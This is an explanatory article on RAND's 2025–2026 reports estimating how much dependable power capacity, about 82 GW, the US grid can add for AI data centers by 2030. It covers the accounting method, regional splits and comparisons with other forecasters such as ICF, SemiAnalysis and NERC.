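# RAND's estimates of how much power the US grid can add for AI by 2030

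## What did RAND study, and what do its terms mean?

RAND, a US nonprofit research institute, published a series of reports in 2025 and 2026 on whether the US power system can supply the data centers that AI companies plan to run by 2030. A data center is a building or campus full of computers. The largest AI data centers use as much electricity as a city.

The series has three main results. RAND's researchers estimated that the US would add about 82 gigawatts (GW) of dependable capacity by 2030. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. They also estimated that reforms to permits, grid connections, power lines and backup generation could add another 92 to 297 GW. Finally, they rated 22 possible sites for large AI data centers and judged that most had moderate potential.

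The first figure, 82 GW, is RAND's estimate of how much deliverable capacity the country would add, as TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026) reports. Not all of it would be left over for AI, because new factories and electric cars will draw on the same additions. *Texas to lead US power growth for AI* (2025), from the energy news service Argus Media, less carefully described the 82 GW as capacity available for data centers.

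### The series, its authors and its funding

The 82 GW figure comes from RAND's capacity report, published in June 2025 with Ismael Arciniegas Rueda as lead author. RAND summarized the report again in a research brief on April 29, 2026, and news outlets were still quoting the figure that August. But the estimate dates from the first half of 2025, and the outlook for new plants changed soon afterwards. After President Trump signed a tax and energy law on July 4, 2025, the consultancy FTI Consulting cut its forecast of solar additions in the eastern US through 2034 from 141 GW to 23 GW and nearly doubled its forecast for gas, Argus Media reported.

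The second study, RAND's brief *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026), covers barriers to adding power. It was published on June 10, 2026, but builds on earlier work. In December 2025, four RAND researchers listed 66 barriers to serving more load in *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race* (Arciniegas Rueda, Bain and colleagues, 2025), and the brief starts from a list of the same length. They wrote that paper as a comment to the US Department of Energy, which had asked for ideas on where to invest in the grid.

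*Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites*, the sites report, followed on March 12, 2026. It assesses 17 Department of Energy sites, two private data centers and three retired power plants. RAND calls it the third report in the series and says it builds on earlier analyses of generation and grid constraints. The barriers report is therefore probably the second, and probably appeared before March 2026, even though its brief came out in June.

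A fourth report, RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus*, published on June 25, 2026, covers hardware rather than power plants and rules. It identifies the electrical equipment that AI data centers need, the weak points in its supply, and how shortages could affect the grid's ability to meet AI demand by 2030.

RAND also published a short commentary in September 2025, RAND (2025), with early estimates of what individual measures could add. These publications are not equally authoritative. RAND peer-reviews its research reports, and its briefs condense reviewed work, but the December 2025 paper belongs to a series that RAND describes as perspectives on timely policy issues.

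RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology initiated the sites and equipment reports itself and paid for them from operating income and philanthropic gifts and grants. By contrast, governments, universities and nonprofits sponsor most RAND research, according to RAND's *How We're Funded*, which lists total revenue of $469.7 million, including $82.1 million from US national security agencies. The reports' summary pages do not name the donors. Kalra (2025), a separate working paper from May 2025, lists Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Founders Pledge and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among the supporters of the RAND center that produced it. The list doesn't establish whether these donors to RAND's technology policy work also funded the grid series. RAND's stated policy is that donors have no influence over findings.

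### Power, energy and the peak hour

Every figure in the series is in gigawatts, and much of the public argument about AI and electricity is in terawatt-hours. The two units measure different things. Power is the rate at which a plant supplies electricity or a customer uses it, and its unit here is the gigawatt. Energy is the amount that adds up over time. A data center that draws 1 GW around the clock for a year uses

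1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8,760 gigawatt-hours = 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh).

US data centers of all kinds used about 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4 percent of national consumption, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate cited in *AI, Data Centers, and the U.S. Electric Grid*, from Harvard's Belfer Center. National consumption was therefore about 4,000 TWh, and a 1 GW campus would add roughly 0.2 percent to it.

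Spread evenly over the year, 176 TWh is a steady draw of about 20 GW. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) cites an estimate from the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, that the peak draw of US data centers in 2024 was 21 to 22 GW. The years and methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but an average that close to the peak is what one would expect from customers whose demand, unlike that of households, barely changes between noon and midnight.

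Converting between gigawatts and terawatt-hours can also reveal inconsistencies in published figures. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites data showing that more than 80 GW of data center capacity could come online in the US by 2030 and could consume more than 800 TWh a year. But 80 GW running at full power all year would consume only about 700 TWh. Either the total is well above 80 GW, or it counts only the computers and leaves out cooling and other equipment. Without knowing which, readers can't reliably compare the forecast with RAND's 82 GW.

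RAND works in gigawatts because a grid can produce plenty of electricity over a year and still run short on one August evening. Plants have to match demand from moment to moment, and batteries can carry only a limited amount of electricity from one hour to another. Planners therefore size the system for its worst hours, usually on a very hot afternoon or a very cold morning, and much of the equipment is used little the rest of the time. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, estimates that average use of the US grid is around 40 percent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Study Says Grid Can Handle AI Power Surge*.

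Take an invented region with 100 GW of dependable supply, average demand of 60 GW and a peak of 95 GW. Judged by its yearly energy, the region has room for dozens of large data centers. Now connect 10 GW of them, all running constantly. Demand in the peak hour rises to 105 GW, and the region is 5 GW short, perhaps for only a few dozen hours a year. (Real planners would have stopped earlier, since they keep a margin in reserve for plants that break down.)

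The shortfall in this example depends on the data centers running at full draw through the peak. Engineers use the term "firm load" for demand that the grid must serve at all hours, including when supply is tight. RAND assumes that data centers are firm load, as TechRepublic notes. That reasonably describes how most of them have operated, but a change in contracts or law could make it untrue. If the data centers cut their draw for those few dozen hours, the invented region would have no shortage.

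### What counts as capacity

The size on a power plant's label is its nameplate capacity, the most it can produce under ideal conditions. Planners who are worried about the peak hour need a different number, the part of the nameplate that they can count on when the grid is under most strain. That part is the plant's accredited capacity, and dividing it by the nameplate gives the capacity accreditation factor:

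capacity accreditation factor = accredited capacity ÷ nameplate capacity.

Suppose planners give gas plants in a region a factor of 80 percent and solar farms a factor of 20 percent. A 500 MW gas plant then counts for 400 MW and a 500 MW solar farm for 100 MW. These percentages are only illustrative, and real ones vary by region, season and the mix of plants already there. The solar farm may produce a lot of cheap energy over the year, but it gets a low factor because demand often peaks around sunset, or on winter mornings before the panels are producing much. Gas plants and batteries have high factors, which is why RAND names them as the projects to connect first. Adding a battery to a solar farm lets it deliver more power in the evening.

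Developers and customers plan about 300 GW of nameplate capacity by 2030. RAND reduces this to 82 GW of what it calls net available capacity by adjusting for reliability (accreditation), projects that fail and old plants that close. Because the figure is net, it is negative in a region where more dependable capacity retires than is added.

RAND also sorts capacity by which side of the customer's electricity meter it is on. Front-of-the-meter plants and batteries feed the public grid. Behind-the-meter equipment is on a customer's premises and reduces what that customer draws from the grid. If a data center needs 500 MW and runs 300 MW of gas generators on its own land, the grid has to supply only 200 MW at the peak, as long as the generators keep running. RAND can add the two kinds together because cutting peak demand on the grid by a megawatt helps as much as adding a megawatt of supply.

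Of the 82 GW, 49 GW comes from behind the meter, meaning equipment on customers' own property, and 33 GW comes from plants that feed the grid. Estimates of what "the grid" will add by 2030 can therefore differ by more than a factor of two, depending on whether they include behind-the-meter equipment.

Data center companies have practical reasons to build behind the meter. According to researchers at the University of Houston, utilities increasingly ask the biggest ones to bring their own power supply, or a solid contract for one, before they may connect. The grid serves most existing US data centers, but the research firm SemiAnalysis expects on-site supply to power well over half of new ones from 2028 on (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, *US Grid Constraints*, 2026).

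Some of this supply adds nothing to the national total. A data center company can contract with an existing power plant next door and take its output before it reaches the public grid, so other customers lose that power. According to the Belfer Center, Texas legislators were worried about this kind of deal when they rewrote the state's rules in 2025. In its equipment report, RAND also treats off-grid supply, or bridge power, as a separate category from the other two.

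### Who runs the grid, and how plants and data centers join it

The grid in the contiguous US consists of three large networks with few links between them, one in the east, one in the west and one in most of Texas. Within these networks, seven grid operators run organized electricity markets, and utilities manage the grid in the remaining areas. A grid operator decides from minute to minute which plants run, balances supply and demand, prevents lines from overloading, and plans for the years ahead. It generally doesn't own the plants or the wires.

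Two of these operators come up often in RAND's work. PJM Interconnection runs the largest US grid, which serves 67 million people in 13 states. Its territory includes northern Virginia, which has the densest cluster of data centers in the world. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas, or ERCOT, runs the grid for most of Texas. Because its network lies within one state and is nearly cut off from neighboring grids, ERCOT is not subject to federal oversight and can change its market rules faster, but it can get little help from those grids in an emergency.

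Too much supply can destabilize the grid, just as too little can. In July 2024, a voltage fluctuation in northern Virginia caused 60 data centers to disconnect at once. The region suddenly had 1,500 MW more supply than demand, and operators had to make emergency adjustments to prevent outages from spreading. The Belfer Center cites the event as a warning about reliability. The region had enough power plants that day, and capacity totals, including RAND's, cannot measure that kind of risk.

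To connect a new power plant, a developer files a request and joins the interconnection queue, the list of proposed projects waiting for studies and agreements. Engineers then model how the plant would affect the surrounding network. If lines or transformers would overload, the engineers work out which upgrades the grid needs, and the developer learns its share of the cost. A developer who still wants to go ahead signs an agreement, builds the plant and starts selling power, but many never get that far. Developers completed 15 percent of the capacity that entered PJM's queue between 2000 and 2018, according to a Berkeley Lab count reported by Argus Media. This share is called the completion rate, and RAND's estimate depends heavily on it.

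A data center joins the grid as a load, drawing power rather than supplying it. Its developer asks the local utility for a certain number of megawatts, and the utility, often with the grid operator, studies whether the local network can deliver them and what it would have to build first. Where the network has spare capacity, the process can take one to two years, according to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*, which is less time than a transmission line usually takes. In the crowded part of northern Virginia, the utility quotes a wait of more than seven years for a data center above 100 MW, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

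Long waits encourage developers to request power for the same data center in several places and see which utility answers first. FTI Consulting calls the resulting requests "phantom loads", and they make it hard to tell how much demand is real. Texas legislators tried to reduce them in June 2025 with Senate Bill 6, which required developers of large loads to disclose more, had the state's utility commission set the share of upgrade costs that those developers must pay, and made data centers subject to possible power cuts in an emergency. The possibility of cuts conflicts slightly with RAND's assumption of firm load, and RAND expects most of the new grid capacity to be in Texas.

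In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center request in the Texas queue and warned that developers who withhold information on ownership, finances, water use or community effects could lose access to the grid (Patel 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). The order also paused new data center connections. The research firm BloombergNEF warned that the order could delay 49.8 GW of load (Patel 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*), though some of that load may be phantom too. Because the pause applies to data centers, Texas can keep adding the power plants in RAND's count while the data centers that want their power wait for a connection.

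## How does RAND get from planned projects to 82 gigawatts?

RAND's *Assessing the United States' Additional AI Power Capacity by 2030* (van Soest, Park and colleagues, 2025) estimates capacity separately on each side of the customer's meter, then adds the results. On the grid side, 151 GW of nameplate capacity becomes 33 GW of net available capacity. On the customers' side, 149 GW becomes 49 GW, bringing the total to 82 GW.

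For the grid side of the estimate, RAND starts with the capacity of the power plants and batteries that developers want to connect. It multiplies that capacity by a completion rate and the capacity accreditation factor, then subtracts the dependable capacity of old plants that owners plan to close.

Behind-the-meter equipment counts only by how much it lowers peak demand on the grid, because grid operators don't call on most of it the way they call on power plants. Strictly, cutting peak demand by a gigawatt is worth slightly more than adding a gigawatt of supply, because planners no longer have to hold a reserve for that demand.

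Written as a formula, the steps that RAND and TechRepublic describe come to this:

net available capacity = sum of (planned capacity × completion rate × capacity accreditation factor) − accredited capacity of retiring plants + cut in peak demand from behind-the-meter equipment.

The sum counts each region and type of plant separately, because a gas plant in Texas and a solar farm in California differ in how likely they are to be built and how much power they can supply when demand peaks. RAND's model may well use finer divisions, such as separate completion rates for projects at different stages of the queue.

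### A worked example

Suppose developers in a region have asked to connect 10 GW of gas plants, 40 GW of solar farms and 20 GW of batteries. Every number in this table is made up.

| Type | Planned | Completion rate | Built | Accreditation factor | Dependable capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 10 GW | 30% | 3 GW | 80% | 2.4 GW |
| Solar | 40 GW | 15% | 6 GW | 20% | 1.2 GW |
| Batteries | 20 GW | 10% | 2 GW | 60% | 1.2 GW |
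| Total | 70 GW | | 11 GW | | 4.8 GW |

Over the same years, a 2 GW coal plant closes. With a factor of 80 percent, the region loses 1.6 GW of dependable capacity, so the net gain on the grid side is 3.2 GW. Households and businesses also install 6 GW of panels, batteries and generators, which cut peak demand by 2 GW. This brings the region's net available capacity to 5.2 GW.

Solar makes up more than half of what developers plan and build here, but only a quarter of the dependable capacity. A data center developer would therefore learn very little from an announcement of 70 GW of new projects, even if it were accurate.

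If the example region built every project in its queue, it would have 8 GW of dependable gas, 8 GW of solar and 12 GW of batteries, or 28 GW in all. Raising every completion rate by one percentage point adds 1 percent of that total, or 0.28 GW. Someone who knew only the 0.28 GW figure could multiply it by 100 to get the 28 GW total.

### At which step does the 151 GW stand?

RAND's numbers don't fit TechRepublic's description of the 151 GW. TechRepublic calls it capacity that the US has plans for and lists completion rates among the later adjustments, which implies that RAND started with 151 GW of proposals and then subtracted the share that would not be completed.

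RAND's September 2025 commentary, *To Meet AI Energy Demands*, estimates that raising all completion rates by one percentage point would add 5 GW, and that raising them by five points would add 26 GW. Dividing each gain by the increase in completion rate, as in the example, shows that the queue must hold 500 to 520 GW of dependable capacity before any project fails. A 151 GW pool is far too small to produce these gains, because even if every plant in it had an accreditation factor of 100 percent, one more point of completion would add only 1.5 GW.

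RAND estimates in the commentary that delaying half of the scheduled retirements would preserve 22 GW, so all of the retirements together must total about 44 GW. Adding that to the net 33 GW gives 77 GW of dependable capacity from new plants. The average completion rate would then be about 15 percent (77 of 520 GW), and the average accreditation factor about 51 percent (77 of 151 GW).

Both percentages are believable. The first is close to the historical national figure, and the second is about what one would expect from a mix of solar farms, batteries and some gas. The press reading gives an absurd result, a negative total. If 151 GW were the starting pool and developers completed 15 percent of it, they would build 23 GW, which is less than the 44 GW of retirements.

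So the 151 GW is almost certainly the nameplate capacity that RAND expects developers to finish by 2030. Dividing it by 15 percent gives a starting pool of about 1,000 GW.

| Grid-side step | Capacity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Projects in the pool, nameplate | about 1,000 GW | implied |
| Projects that get built, nameplate | 151 GW | published |
| Dependable part of those projects | about 77 GW | implied |
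| Dependable capacity of retiring plants | about −44 GW | implied |
| Net available capacity | 33 GW | published |

Out of every 100 GW that developers propose, about 15 GW gets built, just under 8 GW of that is dependable, and a little over 3 GW is left after old plants close. The usual shorthand for the two nameplate figures together, "300 GW of planned capacity", therefore understates what developers have proposed. The sensitivity tests don't cover the 149 GW on the customers' side, most of which doesn't pass through the same queue.

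Outside data broadly support the implied figures. At the end of 2023, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted 1,570 GW of generation and 1,030 GW of storage seeking a connection. RAND's pool of about 1,000 GW would be about 40 percent of the combined total, perhaps because many projects in the queue aim for dates after 2030. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission projected that owners would close 24 GW of coal plants and 14 GW of gas plants through 2028, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. Those 38 GW are probably nameplate capacity, but two more years of closures could plausibly bring the dependable total near 44 GW.

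### What would raise the estimate

RAND's September commentary has five figures for what could raise net available capacity by 2030. Each changes a different part of the formula.

| Measure | RAND's figure | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Raise completion rates by five percentage points | 26 GW | Completion rate |
| Connect projects with high accreditation factors first | 64 GW | Mix of plants built |
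| Fast-track projects at an advanced stage | up to 63 GW | Completion rate, for some projects |
| Delay half of the scheduled retirements | 22 GW | Retirements |
| Pair all solar and wind with storage | up to 30 GW | Accreditation factor |

All five concern the grid side. RAND estimates that the extra 26 GW would bring the total to about 58 GW, which implies a starting point of about 32 or 33 GW. This total excludes behind-the-meter equipment, so it isn't directly comparable to the 82 GW, which includes it. With that equipment counted, the same improvement would raise the total from 82 GW to about 108 GW.

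Raising the completion rate by five percentage points, from about 15 percent, would mean building a third more capacity. The rate by capacity is 24 percent in Texas and 8 percent in California, according to Berkeley Lab figures reported by Argus Media. The country would have to close more than half of its gap with Texas, soon enough for the plants to be running by 2030.

The 64 GW, which RAND calls a potential increase, is harder to accept at face value. It would raise the dependable capacity from new plants from 77 GW to 141 GW. If grid operators still connected only 151 GW of nameplate, the average accreditation factor would have to rise from 51 to 93 percent, and nearly every new project would have to be a gas plant or a very dependable battery. The gas projects in the queue at the end of 2023 couldn't supply the increase alone. Berkeley Lab counted only 79 GW of them, and at an illustrative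 factor of 80 percent, all of them together would provide 63 GW. Developers have since proposed more gas, but most of the gain would still have to come from batteries or from connecting more projects.

The 63 GW figure is also unclear. RAND says policies favoring shovel-ready projects can "deliver up to 63 GW of available capacity". That could mean 63 GW on top of the 33 GW, or a new total of 63 GW, in which case the gain would be about 30 GW. Under either reading, 63 GW is an upper limit, because it depends on completion rates reaching their maximum.

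The five figures add up to 205 GW, more than the 151 GW of total nameplate capacity that RAND seems to expect on the grid side. The total is too high mainly because it counts some projects more than once. For example, a 500 MW battery project might have a signed construction agreement but may still fall through. Finishing it would count toward the gains from higher completion rates, from connecting high-accreditation projects first, and from fast-tracking advanced projects.

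Some changes add more capacity together than they would separately, though, because the calculation multiplies completion rates by accreditation factors. In the invented region, raising all completion rates by five points adds 1.4 GW. Pairing the solar farms with storage would add 1.8 GW if it raised their accreditation factor from 20 to 50 percent. Doing both adds 3.8 GW, more than the 3.2 GW total of the separate gains, because the extra solar farms also have storage.

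Delayed retirements are the closest to a gain that can simply be added to the total, because they are a separate term in the formula. But RAND also suggests letting developers use old plants' grid connections for new plants, and an old plant that stays open keeps its connection. In its June 2026 brief, RAND says more generally that fixing one barrier alone is unlikely to do as much as fixing related ones together, and that faster permits achieve little while the queue is backlogged.

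### Do past completion rates predict future ones?

Each percentage point of completion adds 5 GW to RAND's estimate, so small changes in the completion rate affect it greatly. In an earlier count by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, developers had completed 14 percent of the capacity in connection requests made from 2000 to 2018. The lab's *Queued Up 2025 Edition* (2025), which adds requests from 2019 and runs to the end of 2024, gives a share of 13 percent. Some of the difference may be rounding, but a full one-point fall would lower RAND's grid-side figure from 33 GW to 28 GW.

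The completion rate is higher when measured by number of projects rather than capacity, at 19 percent, which means that big projects fail more often than small ones. Applying that rate to capacity would badly overstate how much gets built. RAND's implied rate of 15 percent suggests that it avoided this mistake.

A more serious problem is that Berkeley Lab's rate covers projects that reached operation at any time up to the end of 2024, while RAND's estimate covers only plants that will be running by 2030. A plant proposed in 2005 had almost twenty years to be completed. The typical project that came online in 2024 had taken 55 months from its request to connect to the grid, compared with 36 months in 2015 and 22 months in 2008. At the 2024 pace, a developer had to enter the queue by about May 2026 to finish by the end of 2030. A long-run completion rate is therefore too generous, because many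 projects that eventually succeed will finish after 2030.

Recent reforms could instead make estimates based on the historical completion rate too low. Berkeley Lab attributes record withdrawals, and fewer new requests, to major changes in how grid operators run their queues. If the projects leaving are mostly speculative, those that stay are more likely to be built than the historical average. But projects also withdraw because they can't get financing or permits, or because the grid upgrades cost too much, and those withdrawals are little evidence that the remaining projects have better prospects.

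An alternative to discounting the whole queue is to start with projects that are already well advanced. These have cleared most of the hurdles that stop others, so their chances are easier to judge. The Niskanen Center's *The Arithmetic of Availability* took roughly this approach and found about 118 GW available at peak times by 2030. That is well above RAND's 82 GW, although the two studies don't count exactly the same things. The method can miss early-stage projects that move quickly, and it can give too much credit to advanced ones that stall while waiting for equipment.

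### Changes in the mix of plants

The 2025 tax and energy law changed the kinds of plants that developers will build, and therefore the average accreditation factor. Argus Media reported that FTI Consulting cut its solar forecast for the eastern US and lowered its forecast for wind additions through 2034 from 30 GW to 4 GW. FTI raised its forecast for batteries from 9 GW to 24 GW and for gas from 57 GW to 110 GW. Total forecast nameplate additions across the four types fell by about a third, from 237 GW to 161 GW.

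Dependable capacity could still rise. If, for illustration, 80 percent of gas capacity, 60 percent of battery capacity and 20 percent of solar and wind capacity count as dependable, the old forecast includes about 85 GW of dependable capacity and the new one about 108 GW. A collapse in renewable construction therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that RAND's estimate is too high.

However, FTI's forecast runs to 2034, four years past RAND's, and Utility Dive noted that gas turbine manufacturers have a years-long backlog of orders. A region could therefore lose its solar projects before 2030 and have to wait until after that for its gas plants.

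Accreditation factors are themselves forecasts. The first batteries in a region cover the sharpest hour or two of the evening peak, and later ones must cover a longer, flatter stretch, so the factor for batteries tends to fall as more connect. This is a particular problem for the 64 GW sensitivity, which relies on adding many of the same kind of project at once. Gas plants can also fall short of their factor in extreme cold. In February 2021, gas and wind equipment in Texas that owners had not prepared for winter failed during a storm, and the outages were massive. Planners had given those gas plants a high factor, but much of the capacity was missing when they needed it most.

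### The 49 gigawatts on customers' property

About 60 percent of RAND's total, or 49 GW, comes from behind the meter, where the uncertainty is instead about how much the equipment cuts peak demand. The 49 GW figure assumes a cut equal to one third of the equipment's 149 GW nameplate capacity. Each percentage point of that ratio changes the estimate by about 1.5 GW, so if the ratio were one quarter, the estimate would fall to 37 GW.

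The right ratio depends on the equipment and who controls it. Rooftop solar helps on hot afternoons but not on dark winter mornings. A home battery can help at either time, but only if it is still charged when demand peaks and someone has arranged for it to discharge. Backup generators could run at any hour, but rules and costs often keep them idle.

RMI, a clean-energy research group, independently reached an estimate near RAND's. Its *Demand Growth Solutions Methodology* (2024) cites an earlier RMI finding that about 60 GW could be available at the peak by 2030. The two estimates are only loosely comparable because RMI included electric cars that charge later and buildings that reduce their use for a few hours, neither of which has a nameplate capacity like a generator's. RMI also credited energy efficiency with cutting the peak by a further 53 GW. An estimate can depend more on what researchers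 include as "behind the meter" than on how carefully they count it.

According to Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026), companies had proposed more than 130 GW of behind-the-meter capacity (data center companies' own power plants) in the US by May 2026, as the largest data center operators tried to avoid waits of up to seven years for a grid connection. That is nearly as much as RAND's 149 GW, but RAND made its estimate a year earlier, so there is no reason to think the two totals cover the same equipment.

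A plant of this kind doesn't free any power for other customers if it arrives along with the data center it serves. For the data center that needs 500 MW and generates 300 MW itself, a forecaster can correctly count the 300 MW as new supply if the full 500 MW is counted as demand. But if the forecaster has already reduced demand to the 200 MW that the grid must supply, adding the 300 MW to supply counts it twice. The same can happen with rooftop solar, which many demand forecasts already subtract. RAND's 82 GW can therefore safely be compared only with forecasts of total demand, before any deduction for customers' own equipment.

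### Why the 82 gigawatts is not reserved for AI

RAND's formula subtracts plant closures but not growth in demand from other customers. In its June 2026 brief, RAND describes the gains from reform as power for AI data centers and other growing loads, and that description also fits the 82 GW.

The *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025), from the power-sector consultancy Grid Strategies, forecasts that demand will grow by about 90 GW from data centers and about 70 GW from all other customers between 2025 and 2030. If the other customers were served first, about 12 GW of RAND's 82 GW would be left for data centers. Grid Strategies warns that its forecast could be too high or too low, so the remainder could easily be 30 GW or negative.

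That subtraction alone is too pessimistic, because RAND measures additions to the grid, which already has some spare capacity. S&P Global's *Navigating US Data Center Energy Demand* estimates that US grids have about 70 GW of excess generating capacity in the most constrained hours. It projects that this surplus will stay near that level for the next few years, with new plants, net of retirements, roughly matching load growth outside data centers.

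The two methods give similar results once 70 GW of other growth is subtracted from RAND's additions, which leaves 12 GW, compared with the change of about zero that S&P Global expects. RAND's 82 GW leaves out both today's spare capacity, which would raise the estimate of power for AI, and competing demand growth, which would lower it. Each is about 70 GW, so they nearly cancel nationally. That is a coincidence, and they may not cancel in a given region, particularly since RAND expects most of the grid-side additions to be in Texas.

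The assumption that data centers are firm load also affects how many data centers the 82 GW can serve, though not how RAND calculates that figure. S&P Global estimates that reliably serving 85 GW of new demand takes about 100 GW of capacity. If the same ratio held for RAND's accredited capacity, 82 GW would support about 70 GW of data centers if there were no other new customers. Data centers that could cut their draw in the worst hours would need less capacity, and Gimon (2025) argues in *Dodging the Firm Fixation for Data Centers and the Grid* that AI loads are less flat than planners assume.

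## Which regions would gain power, and do other forecasts agree?

Texas's main grid, ERCOT, would gain 84 percent of the additional capacity in RAND's estimate, according to Argus Media. If that share applies to the full 82 GW, ERCOT would gain about 69 GW and the rest of the contiguous US about 13 GW. RAND expects available capacity to fall in PJM, the grid that serves northern Virginia's data center cluster, because old plants will close while a backlog of connection requests delays new ones. Other regions could see little growth or a net loss in grid capacity, TechRepublic reports.

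However, the 69 GW for ERCOT is hard to reconcile with RAND's other numbers. Behind-the-meter equipment owned by customers all over the country supplies 49 GW of the national total. Texas has about 9 percent of the US population. If the state also had about 10 percent of that equipment, ERCOT would need a net gain of about 64 GW from grid plants to reach 69 GW, and the grids in all other regions together would lose about 31 GW. RAND's figures imply that about 44 GW of dependable capacity will retire nationally. Even if all of those retirements were outside Texas, developers in the other regions would add only about 13 GW by 2030, which is very little for an area that includes California and the whole eastern half of the country.

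The 84 percent may instead cover only plants that feed the grid. ERCOT would then gain about 28 GW and all other regions together about 5 GW. This reading fits TechRepublic's account, which makes the point about Texas only for those plants. Either way, the public grid outside Texas gains very little.

RAND's Texas figure also depends heavily on how much credit solar farms and batteries are given. ERCOT added more solar between 2021 and 2024 than California's grid operator did. It has no central system for accrediting plants, and planners in some congested parts of the state now give additional solar almost no credit, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis. Forecasters must therefore choose accreditation factors for the region where those factors most affect the national total.

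Argus Media reported that, according to RAND's lead author, Ismael Arciniegas Rueda, new data centers in PJM would have to buy capacity and transmission rights from customers that are already connected, or hope that owners postpone closing power plants. A data center might, for example, take over the rights of a factory that is shutting down. That would get the data center running but add no supply to the region. Postponing closures depends on plant owners and the federal government, and the government has since pushed hard for it.

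### Why a national total says little

Very little of the extra power in Texas can reach Virginia, because ERCOT, the Texas grid, has few links to its neighbors. If Texas gained 28 GW and PJM, the grid that serves most of Virginia, lost 5 GW, the national total would rise by 23 GW, but PJM would still have 5 GW less.

Regions within the large eastern network can send each other more power. During the February 2021 winter storm, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid from Minnesota to Louisiana, imported more than 13 GW. It sent 5 GW of that to the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), its neighbor on the Great Plains, according to Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026), in *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*. But S&P Global points out that even within one market, congested lines can keep spare power from reaching a new data center.

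It is easier to build a data center near available power than to bring the power to it. Argus Media expects ERCOT's speed in connecting new power plants to draw an outsize share of AI data centers to Texas. The national total is therefore most useful to a company that can build anywhere and of little use to one that needs to be in northern Virginia.

### How other forecasts compare

The consulting firm ICF expects far more construction than RAND does. ICF's *Electricity demand growth*, published in June 2026, forecasts that developers will add 445 GW of nameplate capacity from 2026 through 2030. This includes 177 GW of solar, 120 GW of batteries and 77 GW of gas plants that feed the grid, according to Windtech International. Yet ICF sees no spare capacity for demand growth in PJM or ERCOT beyond 2027, according to Howland's *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030* (2026).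 The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, goes further in its summary, saying that neither region has any excess capacity now.

ICF's other figures allow an estimate of how much of the 445 GW is dependable. ICF puts the national surplus above minimum reliability requirements at 26 GW, or about 3 percent of total capacity. By 2030, it expects the surplus to shrink to about 20 GW and peak demand to grow by 14 percent. If 26 GW is 3 percent, total capacity is about 870 GW and the requirement is about 840 GW. A 14 percent rise in the requirement is about 118 GW, so for the surplus to fall by only 6 GW, dependable supply has to grow by about 112 GW after subtracting retirements. Because the 3 percent is rounded, that growth could be from about 95 to 135 GW.

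ICF's 26 GW surplus is also much smaller than S&P Global's estimate of about 70 GW, perhaps because ICF first deducts the reserve that planners must hold. If ICF is right, existing plants can meet much less of the growth in demand from factories, homes and electric cars, and more of RAND's 82 GW will go to those customers.

SemiAnalysis forecasts accredited capacity directly, plant by plant. It expects a net gain of barely 15 GW a year, rising to 20 GW or more by the end of the decade, for a total of roughly 75 to 100 GW over five years.

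| Forecast | Area and period | What it counts | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, grid side | Contiguous US, to 2030 | Accredited, after retirements | 33 GW |
| SemiAnalysis | US, 2026–2030 | Accredited, after retirements | 75–100 GW (implied) |
| ICF | US, 2026–2030 | Accredited, after retirements | about 112 GW (implied) |
| Niskanen Center | US, to 2030 | Available at peak times | about 118 GW |
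| ICF | US, 2026–2030 | Nameplate | 445 GW |
| FTI Consulting | Eastern US, 2025–2034 | Nameplate | 161 GW |

The SemiAnalysis figure covers only the grid, so it is best compared with RAND's 33 GW, which is lower by a factor of two or three. ICF and the Niskanen Center may count some equipment that RAND classifies as behind the meter, so the gap between their estimates and RAND's is less certain.

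Recent growth in capacity is closer to RAND's estimate than to the higher forecasts. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets and enforces reliability standards for the US and Canada. Its *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) found that the capacity available at peak demand grew by only 4.4 GW in a year, after growing by 8.3 GW the year before. Batteries, wind and solar added about 23 GW, but fossil-fueled plants lost about 21 GW. Five more years at those rates would add 22 to 42 GW across the continent, and RAND's 33 GW is in the middle of that range. For any of the higher forecasts to come true, construction would have to speed up a great deal.

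They may also overestimate capacity, as NERC found its own projections had. Industry data from a year earlier projected 1,104 GW of on-peak capacity in 2025, but the actual figure was 1,070 GW. Batteries exceeded expectations, but solar provided only 75 GW instead of the expected 101 GW, which accounted for most of the gap. NERC links the solar shortfall to construction delays and canceled projects.

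NERC found that 13 of 23 areas in North America face supply problems within ten years. It rates ERCOT, PJM and MISO as high risk, according to POWER Magazine. PJM's reserves fall below their target in 2029. ReliabilityFirst, which oversees reliability in the region, calculates that reserves would stay above the target past 2035 if developers built every project in the queue, but it does not expect that to happen.

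NERC rates ERCOT as high risk even though RAND expects it to gain the most capacity, because NERC compares supply with demand and RAND measures only supply. In April 2025, ERCOT forecast that its demand would grow by about 51 GW by 2030. A gain of 69 GW would exceed that growth by about 18 GW, while a gain of 28 GW would fall about 23 GW short. The consultancy Charles River Associates also expects demand in Texas to outpace new generation, according to a report cited in ERCOT's *Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response* (2026). These warnings fit the 28 GW figure better, although ERCOT's demand forecast may be too high.

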